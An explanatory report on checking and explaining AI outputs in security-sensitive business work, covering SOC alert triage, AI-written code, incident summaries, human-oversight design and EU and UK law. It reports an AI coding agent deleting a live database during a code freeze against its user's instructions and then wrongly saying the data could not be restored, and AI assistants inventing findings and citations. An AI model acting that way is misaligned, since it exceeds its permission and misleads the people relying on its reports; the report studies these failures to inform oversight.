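# Checking and Explaining AI Outputs in Security-Sensitive Business Work

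## What does it mean to validate and explain an AI output?

Validating an AI output means checking a particular result from an AI system against evidence, before or after a business acts on it. Explaining the output means giving a person an account of why the system produced it. An AI output here is anything the system produces that a business may act on, such as a verdict on a security alert, a change to a program, an incident summary, a credit score, or a proposed action. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a similarly broad definition, under which a loan system's output is its decision to approve or deny a loan.

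Validation and explanation matter most in security-sensitive settings, where a wrong output can expose systems, data or money, or wrongly block a person. The two are easy to confuse. For example, an analyst who accepts an AI's verdict because the attached reasons read well has not validated it.

### Three kinds of work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. Detection software watches logins, servers and network traffic and raises an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, because ordinary activity often looks suspicious. Alert triage means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it on ("escalate" it) for deeper investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of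 labour in which tier 1 analysts do the triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders. An AI agent doing tier 1 work reads the alert, searches the organisation's logs and returns a verdict.

An AI system that triages security alerts can make two mistakes with very different consequences. Wrongly escalating an alert wastes some of an analyst's time. Wrongly closing one results in a missed attack, which statisticians call a false negative. The alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, and the attack continues.

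In software development, the output is code. A developer or an AI coding system submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change so that they can be reviewed before anyone merges them into the main code. The reviewer, who may be a person or another AI system (an AI reviewer), approves the change, asks for corrections or rejects it. A silent approval, meaning one without any comment, leaves no record of how closely the reviewer read the change. The main danger is a flaw, such as a missing permission check, that never shows in ordinary use but that an attacker can find later.

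Other outputs concern a person directly. A bank's software scores a payment as probable fraud and freezes it, or an access system recommends denying an employee access to a database. Such systems can do harm either by letting a thief through or by shutting an honest customer out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts credit approvals among the automated decisions with serious consequences for individuals (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

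These jobs differ in verifiability, meaning how easily a person can check an output against independent evidence. A code reviewer can run the program. A SOC analyst can query the logs, if they contain the relevant events. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so there is often no evidence to show whether the refusal was correct.

### A worked example: 2,000 alerts a day

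A hypothetical SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks. Its AI tool misses 10% of the attacks and escalates 10% of the harmless alerts. These figures are invented, and are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Invented SOC, one day | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to an analyst | 18 | 198 | 216 |
| Closed by the AI tool | 2 | 1,782 | 1,784 |
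| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

One in 12 escalated alerts is a real attack, so most of the 216 escalations an analyst reviews are false alarms. Among the closed alerts, one in 892 is a real attack, and an analyst who works only from the escalation queue will never see the two missed attacks. Whether the SOC can manage 216 escalations a day depends on its review capacity, which is the number of outputs that qualified people can properly check in a given time.

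Real attacks are probably rarer than the example assumes. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, compared with 1% in the example. At that rate, 2,000 alerts a day would include one real attack every five days.

The 10% miss rate falls between those that Tsegai and colleagues found when they replayed 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. Five common ways of organising an AI agent missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Their own design, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each verdict, missed 3.1%. They tested only one scenario, on a benchmark they built themselves, so a SOC should not expect a 3.1% miss rate on its own alerts.

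### Checking an output and testing a system

Output validation means checking a single result, such as by opening one closed alert and searching the logs to confirm that nothing happened. System validation means testing whether the tool is fit for its use, which requires many cases. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines validation, following the quality standard ISO 9000, as confirmation through objective evidence that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST adds that the test cases should represent the conditions the system will meet in practice.

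Suppose the invented SOC tests its tool, finds that it catches 90% of attacks and decides that this is good enough. The tool has passed, but two of the day's 1,784 closures are still wrong, and the SOC can't tell from the test result which two.

A run of correct outputs also doesn't show that a tool works. If only 20 of 2,000 alerts are real threats, a tool that closes every alert catches none of them but is still right 1,980 times. An analyst who checks 50 of its verdicts at random has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes.

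A system test also measures performance only on the data used. The replayed sample held 225 attack alerts. Of these, 126 came from an attacker guessing at hidden addresses on a web server and 94 from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a common website program. Only two came from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains administrator rights. A miss rate measured on this sample therefore provides almost no evidence of how well the system detects privilege escalation, arguably the step a SOC most needs to catch, although it is informative about noisy scanning. Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, a far higher share than any analyst sees on a working day, so the proportion of false alarms among the alerts the system escalated would not carry over to daily work either.

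*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its framework for oversight, which separates real-time from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report before it does harm, but can't see the trend across patients. In systemic oversight, a designer without access to the individual scan monitors results across many patients for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, and eventually retrains the model.

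### Explanations, logs and model internals

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as the "evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". This definition doesn't require the explanation to be true, so they add a separate principle, explanation accuracy, which requires an explanation to correctly reflect how the system arrived at its output. An explanation that meets this standard is often called faithful, as opposed to one that only sounds right. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. A system can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer or give a made-up reason for a correct one.

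An activity log records which searches the tool ran, when it ran them, and what came back. In NIST's terms, transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. A log provides transparency. It can show that an agent ran four searches and got no records, but not how much the empty results counted towards the verdict.

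The alert experiments show why an analyst may want both. Four of the five common agent designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches returned no records. One of these agents might close an attack alert and explain that it found no related activity. That explanation may well be faithful, since the empty search may be what led the agent to close the alert. But the verdict is still wrong, because an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The analyst needs the log as well as the explanation to see whether the search covered the wrong server or the wrong ten minutes.

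Interpretability research on a model's internals shares vocabulary with NIST's scheme but has a different aim. Researchers study the numerical activity inside a neural network to find out which internal features produce which behaviour, whereas the analyst needs grounds for one verdict, stated in terms of machines, accounts and times. Work on internals may eventually help to test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, but it does not give the analyst a reason to close a particular alert.

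### Where the person stands

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, correct, override or stop an AI system, though legal definitions vary. Practitioners often describe a person's role as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal question, asking what happens if the person does nothing.

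A person is a gate if nothing takes effect without their contribution. For example, a reviewer is a gate when nobody can merge a pull request without a reviewer's approval. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate even when it has become routine, because the process stops without it.

If the output takes effect by default and the person can stop or change it in time, Baum and Laux call the person a switch. A fraud system that freezes an account after two minutes unless an analyst objects puts the analyst in this position. Changing "runs if you approve" to "runs unless you object" changes what happens when the person is distracted, even though it looks like a small adjustment to a screen. Errors go through, whereas under the approval rule the work would have been held up.

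A person can also audit afterwards, by reading logs or a sample of past decisions every day or week. In Baum and Laux's account, this changes only later decisions, for instance through new settings or retraining. An auditor who finds a missed attack can still raise the alarm, but the intruder may have had up to a week to act. A person has control over an output if they can act before it takes effect, even if that is hours after the AI produced it. If a lender releases no decisions until a reviewer has gone through the day's batch, the reviewer still has control over each of them. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that when an AI agent asks for permission after an irreversible step, the person has only been notified and has no control.

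*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises. It recommends matching the level of oversight to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

People can have different roles in overseeing the same tool. In the invented SOC, an analyst decides what to do with each of the 216 escalated alerts, while the 1,784 closed alerts are at most audited. The SOC could truthfully tell a customer that it keeps a human in the loop, even though 89% of the tool's verdicts, including both missed attacks, took effect without a human decision. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that auditors sample decision logs at a defined rate,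 such as 10%, and include different types of outcome. For a SOC, that means sampling closed alerts as well as escalated ones.

### What effective oversight requires

A person in the right position may still be unable to do the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They based this list on arguments from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and did not test it in an experiment. The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so a company cannot make a reviewer responsible for an output merely by writing the reviewer's name next to it. Five practical requirements summarize the literature.

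*Power to change the result.* Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The EDPS cites the English exams regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS checklist includes a job description that explicitly permits overrides, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

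The overseer needs *access to the relevant facts*, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score of 87 and two buttons does not know enough. The overseer does not need perfect knowledge, and how much is enough depends on the stakes.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition because it contributes by helping to meet the other conditions, making a person more likely to obtain the facts and use their power well. They still doubt that an overseer without competence can be effective at all. The EDPS suggests testing operators periodically on decisions they make without the system's help, which would also show whether their skills are fading.

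A reviewer under time pressure may not manage to gather the facts, and if the window for an override is short enough, they cannot intervene either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops recorded how the work felt and did not measure how many errors people caught. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during oversight.

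*Motivation* covers both the wish to do the job properly and the ability to stay focused on it, which Sterz and colleagues list separately as fitting intentions and self-control. Dull work erodes attention. So does a system that is nearly always right, because it encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking or to miss problems the system did not flag. Conflicting duties can also weaken a review, even when the reviewer is fully alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) highlights AI agents that ask their own users for approval, which makes the user the overseer as well. For example, a developer who has promised a feature by Friday and asked a coding agent to write it must then decide whether the agent's code is safe to merge.

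## What can go wrong when a company acts on unchecked AI outputs?

People often notice a wrong AI output quickly, for example when a program crashes or a customer phones about a frozen card. The damage is worse when nobody notices, when the system repeats one error in thousands of places, or when the action can't be undone. An attacker may also have influenced the output. Months later, nobody may be able to explain why the company acted as it did.

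### Errors that raise no alarm

In the invented SOC, the two missed attacks go unnoticed among 1,784 closed alerts. The tool's vendor could still truthfully advertise it as "90% accurate", because 1,800 of its 2,000 verdicts are right. Readers can learn very little about missed attacks from that figure, since 99% of the alerts are harmless. The three tools below each make 200 mistakes a day, so all are 90% accurate.

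| Invented tool | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SOC's own tool | 18 | 2 | 198 |
| A more cautious tool | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| A useless tool | 0 | 20 | 180 |

A buyer needs to know the share of attacks the tool catches (c) and the share of harmless alerts it wrongly escalates (f). To predict what analysts will see, the buyer also needs the base rate (b), which is the share of all alerts that are real attacks. The share of escalations that are real is then

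b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

With a base rate of 1%, a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of escalations that are real attacks is 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or one in 12, which matches the 18 real attacks among 216 escalations. At the base rate of 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large SOC, the same tool would produce about one real attack per 1,100 escalations. Even at a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% for half the escalations to be real attacks.

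Auditing a sample of the closed alerts offers limited protection. If the SOC reviewed a random 10% of its closures, the rate the EDPS gives as an example, it would open 178 alerts a day and have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two missed attacks. These figures assume a tool that catches 90% of attacks, and none of the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested came close to that rate.

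Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. False alarms have long been the standard complaint in SOCs, but the practitioners said that as they delegate more to language models, they worry more about missing attacks through over-reliance.

A single false detail can also go unnoticed. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university SOC and examined 108 tickets that analysts had worked on with it. The assistant called a search tool incorrectly twice, and each time the tool returned a visible error. On another ticket, the assistant listed a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The invented domain fitted the pattern described in the alert, and the draft report presented it just like a real finding.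 The analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the domain had come from.

### Incident summaries that read well and are wrong

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Other people act on those reports, so using a model to write them may be less safe than it looks. At the end of an investigation, an analyst condenses the notes into a summary for the affected teams, auditors and lawyers.

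Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested whether a language model could write security incident summaries alone. They took 50 real incidents at Google, ten each of five common types, and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the investigation notes without the final human summary. Fifteen of the study's 18 security analysts then compared the AI summaries with the original human ones, without being told which was which. In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They said the AI summary omitted important details in 35% of comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%.

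Some of these errors could change what a company does next. One AI summary implied that security software had blocked a piece of malware before it could run, but the malware's first stage had run. A manager who believed the summary might not check what that stage had done to the machine. Another summary included a claim, found nowhere in the notes, that a project owner was working to improve security. Omissions were most common in summaries of malware incidents, where analysts complained of missing details in 62% of comparisons.

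The percentages are shares of comparisons, and each of the 50 AI summaries appeared in about four comparisons, so 42% is not the share of summaries that contained an error. The analysts explained their preferences in their own words and didn't check every sentence against the notes, so they may have missed some errors. The experiments took place between July and December 2024 with a small, fast model. Newer models may well do better, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

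Having a person compare each draft with the notes would catch many of these errors, but it takes time. In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 AI drafts. They reported at least a moderate amount of factual correction in 44% of them and none in 36%. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 seconds for writing a summary from scratch, but this difference could be due to chance. One analyst said that when the AI had made things up, fact-checking and repairing its draft took longer than starting again. The analysts were reading about unfamiliar incidents, which probably accounted for much of the time in both cases. Someone who had just finished the investigation might check a draft faster.

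### Security flaws in AI-written code

A flaw in code can stay hidden longer than an error in a summary. Many alarming figures about AI-written code lack a comparison with human-written code. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, for example, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of the AI-generated code they collected from public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They did not scan human-written code, so readers cannot tell from this figure whether AI made the code less safe.

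Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made that comparison in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, using 787,562 functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) written by people in three programming languages. They gave three AI models each function's written description and asked each model to write its own version. They then ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on every version.

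| Functions with at least one security finding | Human-written | AI-written, range across three models |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.55% | 5.72% to 8.02% |
| Java | 3.00% | 6.14% to 19.56% |
| C | 8.90% | 6.72% to 9.38% |

The AI-written code did worse than the human-written code in Java and somewhat worse in Python. In C, the human-written code had more high-severity findings (13,565) than any model's code (5,941 to 11,491). The lowest AI count makes that model's C code look safer than it was, because about 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed and Semgrep couldn't check them for flaws.

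A finding is a warning from a scanner, and Improta and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flagged code. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, often because they left out error handling and input checks. A scan for dangerous patterns may miss some of these omissions.

The main comparison used older models, including GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. Claude's code had security findings on 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for the human versions. These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because the researchers chose tasks on which the earlier models had produced several findings each. That choice may also have biased the comparison against AI. The gap was clearest in Python, where 7.5% of Claude's functions had a high-severity finding, compared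 with 1.5% of the human ones. In Java and C, the high-severity rates were about equal.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample of real projects to people. That share depends on how much of the code people wrote, as well as on how carefully they wrote it, so it doesn't directly measure how risky AI code is. Taken together, the measurements don't support a single figure for how much riskier AI code is, so a company needs to know how its own model performs in the programming language the company uses.

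### One error in thousands of places

An AI system can also repeat the same flaw many times. In the Java results, code from one model, DeepSeek-Coder, had 30,031 findings for writing sensitive information to a log file, compared with 3,736 in the human versions of the same functions. Code like this usually works as intended, so it passes ordinary tests. The harm comes later, when someone with access to the logs but not to the original data reads the sensitive information.

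People repeat mistakes too. Half of the findings in human-written C were buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. But the human-written functions came from thousands of separate projects with different authors, whereas a company that gives all its developers the same coding assistant could end up with the same weakness in every product. Reviewers who don't recognise the pattern will approve it each time, however many pull requests they check.

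Repetition makes faulty code easier to repair, because once someone has identified a dangerous pattern, a scanner can search for every other instance. Decisions about people are harder to correct. Suppose an access system wrongly treats every employee on parental leave as a former employee and closes their accounts. An engineer can fix the rule in an afternoon, but the company must still find and restore every account, and each closure looks plausible by itself.

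Errors like these can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also influence an AI system's output by planting text in the data it reads. Thurner and colleagues left such attacks off the list of risks they presented to practitioners, but the practitioners kept raising them unprompted. A reviewer who suspects such an attack needs evidence from a source the attacker could not have altered, because the AI's explanation may be based on the same planted text as its output.

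### Actions that are hard to undo

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the system. No human reviewed the deletion beforehand. In *The companies cutting humans for AI*, Triscritti and Kurtzig cite it as the predictable result of leaving people out of a workflow. Both are executives of AI companies, and their article argues for keeping human experts involved.

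The database belonged to a project run by Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who described the episode publicly as it unfolded. He said he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete live data. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

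A gate requiring Lemkin's approval before the agent ran the command would very probably have prevented the loss. He would not have needed to judge the agent's reasoning or read any code, because deleting a live database during a freeze is wrong whatever the reason. But the gate would have worked only if the approval request described plainly what the command would do and Lemkin read it before approving. Separating the databases protects the data even when the reviewer is tired or distracted. Even a careful review afterward would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

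Banstola and colleagues avoided this risk by giving their assistant only tools that read data. It could look up an address or search a log, but not close a ticket, disable an account or change any system. When it made a mistake, the SOC lost only the time spent on a wasted investigation. But this also meant the assistant couldn't stop an attack by itself.

### Decisions that nobody can justify later

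Even when a decision turns out well, a company may have to justify it to an auditor, a customer or a court. Deloitte Australia had this problem in 2025 with a review for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The review examined a computer system that helps impose penalties on welfare recipients. After publication, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

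Deloitte acknowledged some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version, published in October, disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model, although Deloitte did not publicly say the model had caused the errors. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Looking up every reference and comparing every quotation with its source would have caught the nonexistent works and the invented quotation. This ordinary check required no knowledge of how the AI model worked. It would still have taken a reviewer who knew the subject to judge whether the real sources supported the conclusions and whether the analysis of the welfare system was sound. The false references did damage even if every recommendation was right, because readers could no longer trace the reasoning back to its evidence.

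A person can also weaken the record while editing an AI output. Banstola and colleagues classified how analysts used the assistant's drafts. One category covers closing reports from which the analyst deleted the AI's stated uncertainty before closing the ticket as harmless. The analyst may have had a good reason, such as knowing that the device belonged to a colleague who was running a test. But unless the report gives that reason, a later investigator can't tell whether the analyst had resolved the doubt.

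### People also err, and waiting has a cost

One reply is that human work contains errors too, and that a company should compare an AI system with the people it would otherwise rely on. There is some evidence for this. In Kramer and colleagues' comparisons, analysts found factual errors in the human summaries only 4% of the time, but in 41% of them they credited the AI summary with better coverage, often because the human one left details out. One analyst complained that a summary written by a person seemed to contain many hallucinations, the usual term for things an AI model makes up.

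The same experiments suggest that checking can produce better work than either a person or an AI model alone. Two analysts who had not taken part earlier compared the original human summaries with AI drafts that their colleagues had corrected. They preferred the corrected drafts in 77% of comparisons and the human originals in 11%, and rated the rest equal. The AI model may not account for all of the improvement, because an analyst wrote each original during ordinary work, whereas the corrected drafts also benefited from a second person reviewing the incident.

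Delay is a stronger objection to requiring approval in a SOC, because an attack may spread from one machine to the next while a request waits in a queue. How much this matters depends on the action. If an AI tool disconnects a healthy laptop, its owner loses perhaps an hour of work, and an analyst can reconnect it. If the laptop is infected, waiting for approval could do far more damage. But disconnecting a hospital's medication system over a false alarm could harm patients within minutes, and erasing a machine destroys evidence as well as data. Once an infected laptop is off the network, the attack can no longer spread from it, so the analyst has time to check before anyone erases the disk.

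## Which rules require a person to check or explain an AI output?

No general law in the EU, the UK or the United States requires a person to check every AI output. Most duties to check or explain an output depend on how it affects an individual. A lender must give reasons for refusing a loan, but a company that lets software close a security alert usually doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone, even if the attack was real. Some security rules require a company to test its defences or review its code, though software can often do the review.

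### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit scoring, recruitment and managing workers. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer.

Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. They must also describe any technical features that help explain an output. The provider gives this information to the bank, not to the bank's customers.

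Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
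- stop the system safely.

Sterz and colleagues treat understanding and interpreting the system as part of "epistemic access", and they call overriding or stopping it "causal power". But a person can have the power to override an output without being required to look at it. A lender could let an overseer reverse any credit score, have that person look at only some of them, and still comply if this is proportionate to the risk.

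The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Legislators did not require individual checks for credit scores.

Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell workers and their representatives. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people too.

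Article 26 sets no limit on how many outputs one person can oversee. An overseer who needs more time would have to argue that time is part of the "necessary support". The duty on automation bias is also limited, because the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers as asymmetric. It takes experiments to find out whether awareness helps people catch more errors.

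### The right to an explanation, and when these duties start

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a bank employee made the final decision, provided the employee based it on the system's output.

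Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Before the Act was adopted, an analysis published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc therefore questioned how much the article would add to existing data protection law. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Telling someone only that "an AI system assisted our assessment" would not enable them to do that.

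Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out, the requirements for high-risk systems now start on two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring and managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
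| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers Articles 13, 14 and 26, so in December 2026 no lender has to comply with them. A system that is on the market or in service before the date the rules start to apply to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without taking on these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

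The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. But the right it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are postponed. The more natural reading is that nobody can use the right until December 2027, though someone refused a loan could argue that it applies from August 2026.

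Companies also have few technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement, but no such standard for human oversight existed at that point.

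### Security tools and fraud detection outside the high-risk class

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a high-risk system remains high-risk when a human reviewer is added. The consultation on the draft closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, so the examples below could still change.

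In critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, the Act's high-risk class covers only AI systems that are "safety components". The Commission interprets these as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks of injury or physical damage. Under this interpretation, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre can be high-risk, but one used solely for cybersecurity is not. The Commission's examples of cybersecurity systems include honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) and tools that detect unauthorised access.

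Most alert triage would therefore fall outside the high-risk class, even at an electricity company where a missed attack could cut off the power. But the exclusion applies only to the infrastructure category, so a security tool that also evaluates employees can still be high-risk as an employment system.

The Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. According to the Commission's draft, fraud detection must be the system's main intended use. A tool that spots forged bank statements in loan applications qualifies, even if the lender later uses its findings in the credit assessment. Anti-money-laundering tools don't qualify for the exemption, but they are also outside the high-risk class unless they help to assess creditworthiness.

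The result can look arbitrary to the person affected. Suppose a public authority uses AI to flag benefit claims for possible fraud, and a case handler investigates each flagged claim. The Commission considers that system high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a payment. A bank's fraud system can delay someone's wages for just as long without being classed as high-risk.

A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed use if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as translating an application for a case handler. This exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A provider also cannot avoid the duties by splitting a credit decision among several AI agents, because the Commission treats them as one system if their combined output materially influences the decision.

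### When a score counts as a decision under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, provides most of the protection outside the high-risk class, and within it until the postponed duties begin. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents.

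When a company relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, the person affected can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The company must therefore have someone check the decision, but usually only after it is made and only for people who ask. For example, a lender could automatically refuse 1,000 applicants and review only the 15 who object.

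Under the guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and routinely applying an automated result without any real influence over it does not count as human review.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another way of avoiding the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to meet their payment commitments. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details, arguing that its clients made the actual decisions.

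The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation of the score from either of them, because the bank doesn't know how the agency calculated it and the agency would say it hadn't made a decision.

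The judges did not define "draws strongly" as a percentage. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores is clearly at risk, but one whose staff regularly approve such applicants after examining their income can better argue that the score is only one piece of evidence. The ruling concerned credit scores, but its reasoning could also apply to a vendor that sells fraud or employee-risk scores.

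A second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) of February 2025, dealt with what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company that assessed her must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result.

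The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Sending the customer the algorithm or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. Suppose a company rejects a customer and explains, "You moved house three times in two years; with one move, we would have accepted you." She can check and dispute the number of moves, whereas she would learn almost nothing useful from "your score was 412 and we require 450."

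The words "actually applied" in effect legally require an AI-generated explanation to be faithful, in the sense used by Phillips and colleagues. The company has not met the duty if a language model writes a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation, however clear the text is.

A company that considers part of the answer a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure in such cases.

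This right to an explanation is certain only for decisions that Article 22 covers. If an employee genuinely weighs the case and decides, the refused customer may have no right to an explanation until Article 86 of the AI Act applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package on data rules, so a company should check the current text before relying on it.

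### What counts as human involvement in the UK and California

Since February 2026, UK law has classed a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, addresses cases where an employee only clicks "confirm". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but ministers can issue regulations that settle particular kinds of case.

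The UK lets companies automate decisions in more situations than the EU does. Under the EU's GDPR, a company needs a contract, a law or consent to justify a solely automated decision with significant effects. UK companies can generally make such decisions as long as they give the person affected information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

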